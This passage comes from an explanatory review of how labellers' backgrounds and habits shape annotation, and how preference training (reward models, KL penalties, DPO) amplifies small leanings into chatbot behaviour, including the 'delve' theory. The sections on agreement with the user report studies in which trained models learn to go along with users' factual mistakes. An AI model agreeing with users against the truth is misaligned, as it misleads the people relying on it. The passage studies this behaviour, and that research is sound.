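Other recent studies do find links with demographic groups, though not always the same ones. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines comments that split raters into opposing camps. Ethnicity helped to explain the split in every dataset except that of Sap and colleagues. Gender did so in two, including DICES-990, in which people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The effect of age varied between datasets. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, political ideology had the strongest association with the labels, up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the roughly 3,000 sets of labels apparently came from 34 workers, an average of about seven for each of the five categories of ideology, so one or two unusual workers could produce much of the association.

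### Education and first language

Education had different effects in POPQUORN's three tasks. Graduates rated emails as less polite than people with a high school education did. People with graduate degrees scored higher on reading, and offensiveness ratings hardly differed by education. Pei and Jurgens suggest that more educated people tend to have higher social status, and that people of higher status expect more politeness. Graduates may instead write more emails at work and have stricter standards for them. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. People with graduate degrees were no harsher on emails than people with college degrees, so strictness does not simply rise with years of schooling.

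In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) studied labels that mark personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They trained classifiers on labels from different groups and tested them on labels from a mixed group. Classifiers trained on labels from people with at most a high school education had an average F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for labels from people with more schooling. The language gap was wider, with scores of 0.82 for labels from native English speakers and 0.76 for labels from non-native speakers. Classifiers trained on labels from men and from women performed about the same.

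The native speakers' classifier predicted the non-native speakers' labels better than the non-native speakers' own classifier did (0.82 against 0.79). Similarly, the less educated group's classifier predicted both education groups' labels better than the more educated group's classifier did. If each group had its own idea of an attack, its own classifier should predict its labels best. The groups may instead have differed mainly in how readily they called something an attack, since the native speakers' and less educated group's classifiers caught more of the attacks in every test set. Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at spotting attacks, but the result could also mean that they take offence more easily, because there are no independently correct labels to check against.

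Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), also reports that labellers' first language significantly influenced their labels in a large experiment on hate speech. The evidence that education affects labels is weaker and less consistent. Education had no reliable effect of its own on judgements of offensiveness in the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues.

These studies also measure education only by highest qualification, so two people with bachelor's degrees count as the same even if one went to school in Nairobi and the other in Ohio. The results therefore cannot show whether a particular school system leaves a trace in people's judgements, especially since most of the raters were in the United States.

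### How little background explains

A real difference between group averages can still be of little use for predicting a single rating. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in ten datasets could be explained by everything known about the labellers. The table shows six of these datasets and, for comparison, votes in the 2012 US presidential election. Figures are percentages of the total variation in the ratings.

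| Task | Known about the people | Explained by background | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions (87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9 | 29.0 | 68.1 |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5 | 56.6 | 38.9 |
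| Irony (five countries) | Demographics | 9.1 | 19.8 | 71.1 |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6 | 24.3 | 65.1 |
| Presidential vote | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9 | – | 28.1 |

Background explained most of how Americans voted but never more than 11% of how people labelled text. It explained almost nothing even in the dataset with volunteers from 87 countries. Al Kuwatly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Salminen and colleagues, which compared crowd workers from 50 countries and found highly significant differences between countries. The earlier study's title adds that interpretations of online hate vary "more by individual".

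Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict a person's labels when it already has examples of that person's labels. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average.) They trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same relative sizes. Models with the real groups did not predict labels significantly better than models with random groups or no groups.

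*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographic details help a model, Llama 3, predict people's labels. The study covered 2,614 labellers and five tasks, one of which was rating the safety of chatbot conversations from DICES. For people whose labels it had seen before, the model predicted somewhat better when it received their age, gender, race and education, and much better when it received an identification number. The model may already have learned these people's habits, including the ones they share with a group, so the study also tested people whose labels it had never seen. For them, the demographic details barely helped.

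The researchers then found that the gains from adding demographic details came mostly from people with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test set had. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can link it to how she usually rates. For people whose combination was common, the details made no consistent difference.

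Models can learn the habits of individual labellers. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a learned representation of each labeller, of their past labels, or both. This improved predictions on six of eight datasets. One model's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments that 82 people labelled for emotion.

These prediction tests tend to miss small differences between groups. A model that has to pick one of five ratings will usually pick the same one whether the expected rating is 2.9 or 3.1, so a 0.2-point difference between groups may not affect the model's score. The tests show that age, gender, race and education are poor substitutes for knowing the person, but they don't show that the groups have the same average.

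### How a clear gap can explain so little

A simple model of a rating makes the two sets of findings compatible. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, made up of the item's true value, an error due to the item's difficulty, the labeller's stable tendency, and noise from the situation, such as tiredness or distraction. The two item terms can be combined here, and the stable tendency can be split into a part shared with people of the same background and a part that is the person's own:

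rating = overall average + item + group + individual + residual

The residual is everything else, including slips, mood and one person's reaction to a particular text. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. Dividing one part's variance by the total gives an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between items, groups or individual labellers.

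Suppose 260 people, half from each of two groups, rate 50 comments each on a five-point scale, and one group's ratings are 0.4 points higher on average. Each group's average is then 0.2 points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.2², or 0.04. Suppose also that the variance is 0.36 between comments, 0.20 between individuals within a group, and 0.60 for the residual. Of the total variance of 1.20, groups account for 3%, individuals within groups for 17%, comments for 30% and the residual for 50%. The intraclass correlation for labellers combines the group and individual variance, giving (0.04 + 0.20)/1.20, or 20%.

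With this many people, the gap is easy to detect, at about seven times its standard error. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the lower-rating group will have the higher average about a quarter of the time. If we predict a single rating from the comment's average, we will typically be off by 0.92 points. Knowing the person's group reduces that error to 0.89, and knowing the person's own average reduces it to 0.77. *Beyond Demographics* found much the same pattern.

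Background predicts little about any one labeller's ratings, but it can matter to a developer who hires a whole workforce. If the developer recruits 400 people from the higher-rating group alone, their individual leanings almost cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.02 points in the dataset's average. The group's lean of 0.2 points remains. A trait that explains 3% of the variation can thus shift every average in the dataset, so it makes sense to check the mix of labellers.

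The model also helps explain why two figures from Sap and colleagues' data differ so much. Racist beliefs accounted for 33% of the variation in their first study, but in Hu and Collier's table all the attitudes and demographics together account for only 4.5%. The 33% is for each person's average rating of five similar posts. Averaging removes much of the residual, and because everyone rated the same posts, differences between posts add no variation. The 4.5% is for single ratings of hundreds of different posts in a follow-up study.

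Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the follow-up, conservative workers rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, while workers with racist beliefs rated prejudiced posts as less so. If a group rates half of the posts 0.4 points higher than everyone else and the other half 0.4 points lower, its average is the same as everyone else's, and a regression with only one term for the group will put the whole difference into the residual. Hu and Collier's regressions had no terms for combinations of traits and wording, so their percentages are best read as what background explains by simple addition. Maurer and colleagues, who did include such terms, found that these combinations made up about 40% of the reliable effects in D3CODE. For example, women tended to give higher ratings to posts with slurs related to prostitution.

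Apparent differences between groups of labellers need checking against the texts they labelled. In the hate speech dataset, Hindu labellers seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues looked at the posts and found that Hindu labellers had by chance received more of those with unusual spellings, and had tended to rate them as not hateful. Each post had only about four labellers, so this chance imbalance looked like a cultural difference.

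### Tasks with a checkable answer

Where a task has a correct answer, education may affect the labels through skill. Pei and Jurgens propose this for the reading task, in which people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with a high school education. They point out that people with graduate degrees are more likely to have jobs that involve a lot of reading. But the score does not measure comprehension alone. Workers mostly found the right answer but often highlighted more words than the answer key included, which lowered their scores. When the researchers checked 50 imperfect answers, they also found eight cases in which the worker was right and the key was wrong.

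*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences between labellers on tasks that touch less on social questions, such as sentiment and natural language inference. In some cases, even individual labellers differ little on average. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) attributes 34% of the variation in correctness scores to the question, 1% to the labeller and 65% to the residual. Replacing one labeller with another would hardly change the average score, but it could change many individual scores, because the residual includes each labeller's reactions to particular answers.

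Shared training does not remove disagreement either. In HealthBench, a test of medical advice from chatbots, doctors judge whether a reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the doctors disagreed in roughly 23% of cases. Differences between criteria explained about 16% of the variation in whether a reply passed, but only about 4% of the variation in whether the doctors disagreed. So the disagreement did not come mainly from a few badly worded criteria that a developer could rewrite.

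Quality control differs between the two kinds of task. On a reading task, a developer can mix in questions with known answers and drop workers who get them wrong. An offensiveness task has no known answers, so developers usually check how well workers agree with each other instead. Pei and Jurgens used an agreement score in their pilot study and removed one of eight raters. Such a filter catches people who click at random, but it can also remove a careful reader from a minority that sees the comments differently. If it does, the remaining labels will agree more but represent fewer people.

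### Habits that form during the work

Some patterns come from the job itself and would probably appear with any workforce. Beck's thesis reports that workers became significantly less likely to label a statement as hateful or offensive as a task went on, though the effect was small. They may have been tired, grown used to harsh language, or compared each statement with worse ones they had already seen. A developer who shows everyone the statements in the same order will get milder labels for the later ones and may conclude that those statements are milder. Shuffling the order for each worker spreads the effect evenly over the statements, but long sessions will still produce fewer "hateful" labels overall.

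In Beck's experiment, labels also changed significantly depending on whether workers answered two questions about a statement on one screen or on two. A developer who redesigns the labelling tool between two rounds of work could therefore mistake the effect of the new layout for a difference between the two groups of workers.

The effect of speed is harder to study. POPQUORN's raters typically took 13 minutes over 50 comments, or about 16 seconds to read and label each one. *Beyond Consensus* notes that workers may give careless or strategic labels to earn more. Random clicks by hurried workers mostly average out, but the labels will be skewed if many workers share a habit, such as choosing "not offensive" because it is the first option or needs no explanation.

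People also use the same answer options in different ways. In *P1SCO* (2026), where labellers could attach several labels to each post, men, people under 25 and US nationals attached more labels than others. They may have seen the posts differently, or may just have been more inclined to choose several labels. On a five-point scale, one person may use only 1 and 5 while another stays between 2 and 4, and the two can have the same average. A model with a single term for each labeller captures how severe people are, but not how widely they spread their ratings.

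In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two ways. In one round, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and picked the better one, or neither. A student's ratings and choices agreed 60% of the time and favoured opposite responses 12% of the time. When two students compared the same pair directly, they agreed 59% of the time. After a correction for chance, students agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with each other (0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement).

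Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since no student did the same round twice. But the two formats also made different pairs hard to judge. Only about a quarter of the pairs that students strongly disagreed on in one format caused strong disagreement in the other. A student may give two responses a 4 when rating them separately, then notice when seeing them together that one is longer or more polite, and choose it for that reason.

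Having labellers choose between two responses removes the effect of how lenient or severe they are overall. A labeller who would score every response half a point too high still prefers the same one. A liking for long or polite responses still affects the choice, because it can make one of the two seem better.

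## How small leanings in comparisons become model behaviour

When labellers compare two responses, a slight preference for one style may decide only a few choices in a hundred, but preference training can still turn it into a strong habit in the model. The strength of the habit depends on the scores the developer derives from the choices and on how far training moves the model towards high-scoring responses.

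### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score *r*, and the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability.

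A reward model is usually a language model that outputs one number instead of text. The developer adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good replies, one formal and one casual, and choose the formal one 52.5% of the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals 0.525, which makes the gap log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10. With enough such pairs, the reward model will score formal replies about 0.10 higher.

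The same 52.5% can come from very different groups of labellers. Every labeller might choose the formal reply slightly more often than not, or 95% might have no preference while the other 5% always choose it. The reward model learns the same gap either way, so a few labellers with a consistent taste are enough to produce it.

### From scores to behaviour

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the text coherent and makes it harder for the chatbot to exploit flaws in the reward model. Training maximises:

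average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. A small β makes the penalty weak.

To find the best possible model, write *p*₀(*y*) for the starting model's probability of giving response *y* to some prompt, and *p*(*y*) for the new model's. Now define a target:

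*t*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the target into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β × KL(*p* ‖ *t*). The first term does not depend on the new model, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is *p* = *t*. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. For two responses, *Z* cancels:

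*t*(A)/*t*(B) = *p*₀(A)/*p*₀(B) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β)

A gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of a formal reply by about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 7.4 at β = 0.05. The table shows the resulting share of formal replies.

| Formal replies before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 65% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 13% |

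At β = 1, a model that started out neutral ends up writing formally exactly as often as the labellers chose formal answers. The labellers' odds are 0.525/0.475, or 1.105, and training raises them to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power at β = 0.1. The bottom row shows that a lean has little effect on a style the starting model rarely uses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the choices themselves. Solving the formula for the target gives the reward as β log[*t*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and so share the same *Z*, which disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

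*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[*p*(A)/*p*₀(A)] − β log[*p*(B)/*p*₀(B)])

The developer adjusts the chatbot until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, describe this as mathematically equivalent to training with a reward model. In the example, the expression in brackets must equal 0.10, so at β = 0.1 the odds of a formal reply again rise by a factor of 2.7.

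### Where the formula and practice part

The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make these assumptions in their own analysis and point out that deployed systems only approximate them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.)

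With limited data, chance alone can produce a lean. If labellers have no preference about formality, 1,000 comparisons that bear on it will still split at least 2.5 percentage points away from even about 11% of the time. Training amplifies a chance lean exactly as it would a real preference.

An overall percentage can also mislead when the lean varies between pairings. Suppose formal replies win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because they are far too stiff. Labellers then choose the formal reply 54% of the time, but the average gap in log-odds is about −0.1. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak training pressure the direction of change depends on the average gap, so this model would become less formal. Under strong pressure, a few replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction again.

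The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different chatbots.

Developers also use a wide range of penalties. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tried weights from 0.3 down to 0.01, and in one series of runs the final reward rose from 0.76 to 2.56 as the penalty fell. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls 0.001 a common setting. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds by more than 10⁴³. No real run gets near that figure, and with so weak a penalty the outcome depends mostly on when the developer stops training. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of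 training for mathematics, treats 0.04 as a large value. Many runs with weak penalties reward answers that a computer can check, so these settings may not apply to training on labellers' preferences.

The chatbot may also be unable to represent the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β will then push the chatbot towards a narrow set of high-reward responses, even if the target is varied.

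### Length and formatting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of labellers with reward models. The researchers used a language model to rewrite responses so that the two versions of each differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers also counted how often responses with some of these features were preferred in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data.

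When only one of two training responses used a list or similar structure, that response won 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. People preferred the structured version of those pairs about as often, so the reward models had learned the preference for structure at about its real strength rather than amplifying it. The rate was lower in the training data because those responses also differed in accuracy and detail, while the rewritten pairs differed in almost nothing but structure.

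Jargon gives a different result. Responses with jargon had won only 54.4% of the time in the training data, but on the rewritten pairs the reward models favoured them far more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness produced a similar level of disagreement. Averaged over all five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer a response with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to prefer it (+0.36). The reward models also preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

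For jargon and vagueness, most of the excess seems to arise in the reward model. But the judges were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models, so part of the difference could come from differences between the two groups of people. The training data, a collection called Skywork, also mixes human labels with labels from models, so the 65.5% and 54.4% do not reflect human preferences alone.

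Correcting one leaning can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model trained on preference data, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended. They also sounded more confident, and accuracy fell on open trivia questions but did not change on a multiple-choice test. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

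Preference data rarely show which feature a labeller was responding to. If long replies also tend to sound confident, either feature can explain the same choices, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them. When the developer removes the reward for one, training can reinforce the other instead. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

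### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that labellers reward agreement. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 mark how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a regression to predict the labellers' choices from these differences. A single feature changed a response's probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped a response win.

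A response that wins 56% of the time, six points above chance, has a reward gap of 0.24, which multiplies its odds by about 11 at β = 0.1. But in practice, when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select responses or train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. A reward model scores many qualities at once, and the reward for truthfulness can offset the reward for agreeing with the user.

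Shapira and colleagues predicted more precisely where agreement with the user should increase. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

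They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less often on the others. The model also agreed with users more after full preference training than before it.

This is good evidence that reward gaps steer behaviour in the predicted direction. It is weaker evidence about the labellers, because the experiment starts from finished reward models. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a gap would arise if labellers preferred replies that agree with the user, but they did not check whether the labellers behind these reward models had that preference. They suggest that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, since that person may hold the misconception in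 the prompt. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would test this.

A labeller's temporary state may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit comparisons for it, on the grounds that a reward model can learn a passing shift in judgement as well as a lasting preference.

### Familiar text

Post-trained models often give a much narrower range of responses than base models, a problem known as mode collapse. For example, a model may respond with the same pun every time it is asked for a joke about coffee. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this problem to labellers' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things they have encountered before or can process easily.

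To measure the bias, they used a base model's log-probability for a response as a sign of how typical it is, and treated the reward as:

*r*(*y*) = true usefulness + α × log *p*₀(*y*)

They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

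Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises *p*₀(*y*) to the power 1 + α/β. If two jokes are equally good, the more familiar one becomes even more likely. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a 60–40 split between them becomes 94–6.

That calculation overstates the effect, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs a weight for the whole response. For a joke of 20 tokens, that weight is 0.57/20, or about 0.03, which makes the power about 1.3 and turns the 60–40 split into 63–37. The HelpSteer result is solid evidence that raters favour typical responses, but it does not show that this preference is strong enough to cause mode collapse. Typical wording may also be clearer, which would justify some of the preference.

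The bias also appears in labels made by AI. In a further test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the winning response the higher probability 52 to 62% of the time. The range was 58 to 60% for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and 52 to 56% for a set of summaries that people had judged. The pairs were not matched on correctness, so the base models may have favoured the winners partly because those responses were correct.

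*Verbalized Sampling* proposes restoring variety by asking the model for several responses together with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Most of the gain came from asking for several responses. For poems, the diversity score was 11.4 with an ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a request for a list, and 21.9 when the prompt also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. So a good deal of variety survives preference training, but we can't tell from the prompt's success what had suppressed it.

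Two papers from 2026 suggest that collapse can be severe but is not inevitable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, models that were supposed to choose evenly between options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce responses that are too varied.

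### Labellers, reward model or optimiser?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode collapse is the correct solution to the objective developers set. With a weak KL penalty, a tiny difference in reward is enough to make one response dominate, even if training works perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only restraining it.

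This account only partly competes with the labeller explanation. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged at any β, so an ideal optimiser cannot create a preference for formality without a gap in rewards. When there is a gap, β determines how much it changes the odds. But the gap need not come from labellers. A reward model that mistakenly overrates formal replies by 0.10 will have the same effect on the chatbot as one that learned a gap of that size from labellers' preferences.

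A model can also lose variety before any comparison takes place. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

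| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and trained on a wider mix of sources, which restored some of the diversity and left more for DPO to remove. The two versions went through the same stages with different data, so the data seem to influence where the collapse happens. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the loss was harmful.

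Models generated most of these data, and GPT models judged some of the preference pairs. Diversity can therefore collapse sharply with little or no human preference for familiar text. RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning need not be the main cause either, but its rewards did not cover creative writing. On school mathematics problems, where rewards did apply, the reinforcement learning stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

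Other models may lose diversity at a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity while DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a cliché about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The model could have picked up the cliché by imitating those stories, without any judge preferring it.

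Repeated training can add further excess even if no labeller's preference changes. In the methods that Kim and colleagues studied, a model writes new responses, a model judges them, and the next round trains on the result. With each round, the features that decided which response won drifted further from those in the original data. If each round also measures its penalty from the latest model, a constant gap of 0.10 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 each time, or by about 55 after four rounds.

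To separate these explanations, a developer needs three measurements. The first is how often the original labellers choose each style in pairs that differ only in style, which gives the gap the reward model should learn. The second is the reward gap the model actually assigns to those pairs. If it is larger than the labellers' choices imply, that suggests the reward model is adding to the preference. The third is how often the chatbot uses the style after training at several values of β. If the odds rise by more than a factor of exp(reward gap/β), the optimiser or another stage of training is adding to the effect. If the rise matches the formula and the reward gap matches the labellers' choices, then the labellers determined which style the chatbot came to favour, and the developer's choice of β determined how strongly.

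None of these studies took all three measurements with the same labellers. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to testing the link between data and reward model. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the losing response, and trained the reward models on these pairs too. The reward models' disagreement with human judges fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose by about 4 or 5 for structure and agreement, which the models had not overvalued to begin with. So a developer's choice of training pairs can change which features a reward model scores highly, even if the labellers stay the same.

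## Did labellers' English pass into chatbots?

If a preference of two or three percentage points in labellers' choices can become a chatbot's habit, labellers who favour certain words could spread them to millions of users. The best-known supposed case is "delve". In the popular account, ChatGPT overuses the word because people in Nigeria or Kenya, where it is ordinary formal English, helped to train it. Parts of this account have some support, but no study has traced the word from African labellers into a chatbot.

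### Where the "delve" story came from

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had lost sympathy for a business pitch when he noticed the word "delve". Many of the people who objected were from Nigeria, where the word is not unusual, according to an essay quoted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025). On 16 April, the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern offered a theory that linked the word to labelling work. The programmer Simon Willison summarised it in a blog post with the same title as Hern's column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. In his summary, companies such as OpenAI outsource labelling to countries like Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Labellers there vote for the best chatbot responses, so the chatbots may learn to favour Nigerian English. Willison called the theory "pretty solid".

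The theory combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- "Delve" is more common in these labellers' English than in the English of other people who might have done the work.
- The labellers wrote or compared responses for the chatbot in question.
- They chose responses with "delve" more often than other labellers would have.
- Post-training turned their preference into more frequent use of the word.

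The comparison with other labellers is essential. If people everywhere liked the word equally, the chatbot would have picked it up from any workforce, and its habit would not reflect these labellers' English in particular.

### How common the word is in Nigerian English

The Nigerian writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, in *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, treats "delve" as typical Nigerian vocabulary, along with "exorbitant" for "expensive" and "panacea" for "solution". He conjectures that Nigerians may have learned such words from *Reader's Digest*, which had a vocabulary puzzle. Many of his schoolfriends' parents subscribed to the magazine.

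Word counts are less clear evidence. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific writing and searched for them in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one country's English. But most of the collections have only about a million words, which is small for comparing words that may occur a few times per million.

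Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found a difference in the direction the theory predicts. Chooi counted bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). Five bigrams contained "delve" in about 400,000 words of Nigerian English, compared with 22 in 7 million words of US English, which makes the Nigerian rate four times the US rate. However, each use of a word normally produces two bigrams, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the Nigerian figure probably represents only two or three uses.

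Even a real fourfold difference would be far smaller than ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". When Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts for biomedical papers, forms of the word appeared about 218 times per million words, compared with under 2 per million in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. If Nigerian usage was the source, training must have amplified it greatly.

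The essay quoted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* describes a version of the theory in which "delve" comes from Nigerian text on the internet rather than from labellers. If so, base models should overuse the word too. Chooi's counts for Llama, Meta's family of open models, suggest that they don't, though the counts are too small to settle the matter. The base models seldom used "delve", and the post-trained ones used it several times as often. Juzek and Ward also found that most of their 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, although "boasts", for example, was more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

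### Who compared the responses

The best-documented Kenyan project for OpenAI is an unlikely source of "delve". TIME describes workers at Sama classifying toxic text, a task that gave them no direct way to reward a model for using a particular word.

Other African labellers may have compared responses. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Mophat Okinyi (2024) describes working for both Sama and Remotasks, a platform through which Scale AI buys labelling. His biography describes his role in training chatbots, including ChatGPT, as crucial, but does not specify his tasks. Remotasks workers also did work unrelated to chatbots. Gold gives laser scans from cars as an example of the data such workers label.

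Josh Dzieza, who had interviewed labellers in several countries, told Marketplace in *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023) that those he met in the United States mostly did specialised language work, such as rating chatbot responses, for $15 to $30 an hour or more. Those he met in Kenya earned a dollar or two an hour, and he did not say what they worked on. His interviews are a limited sample, but they are a good reason not to assume that Africans did most of the comparing.

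Nigerian or Kenyan labellers are an even weaker explanation for the English of recent chatbots. Remotasks cut off both countries in March 2024, and in 2026 Techsoma reported that workers in African countries faced access restrictions that workers in Western markets did not.

### Which words people prefer

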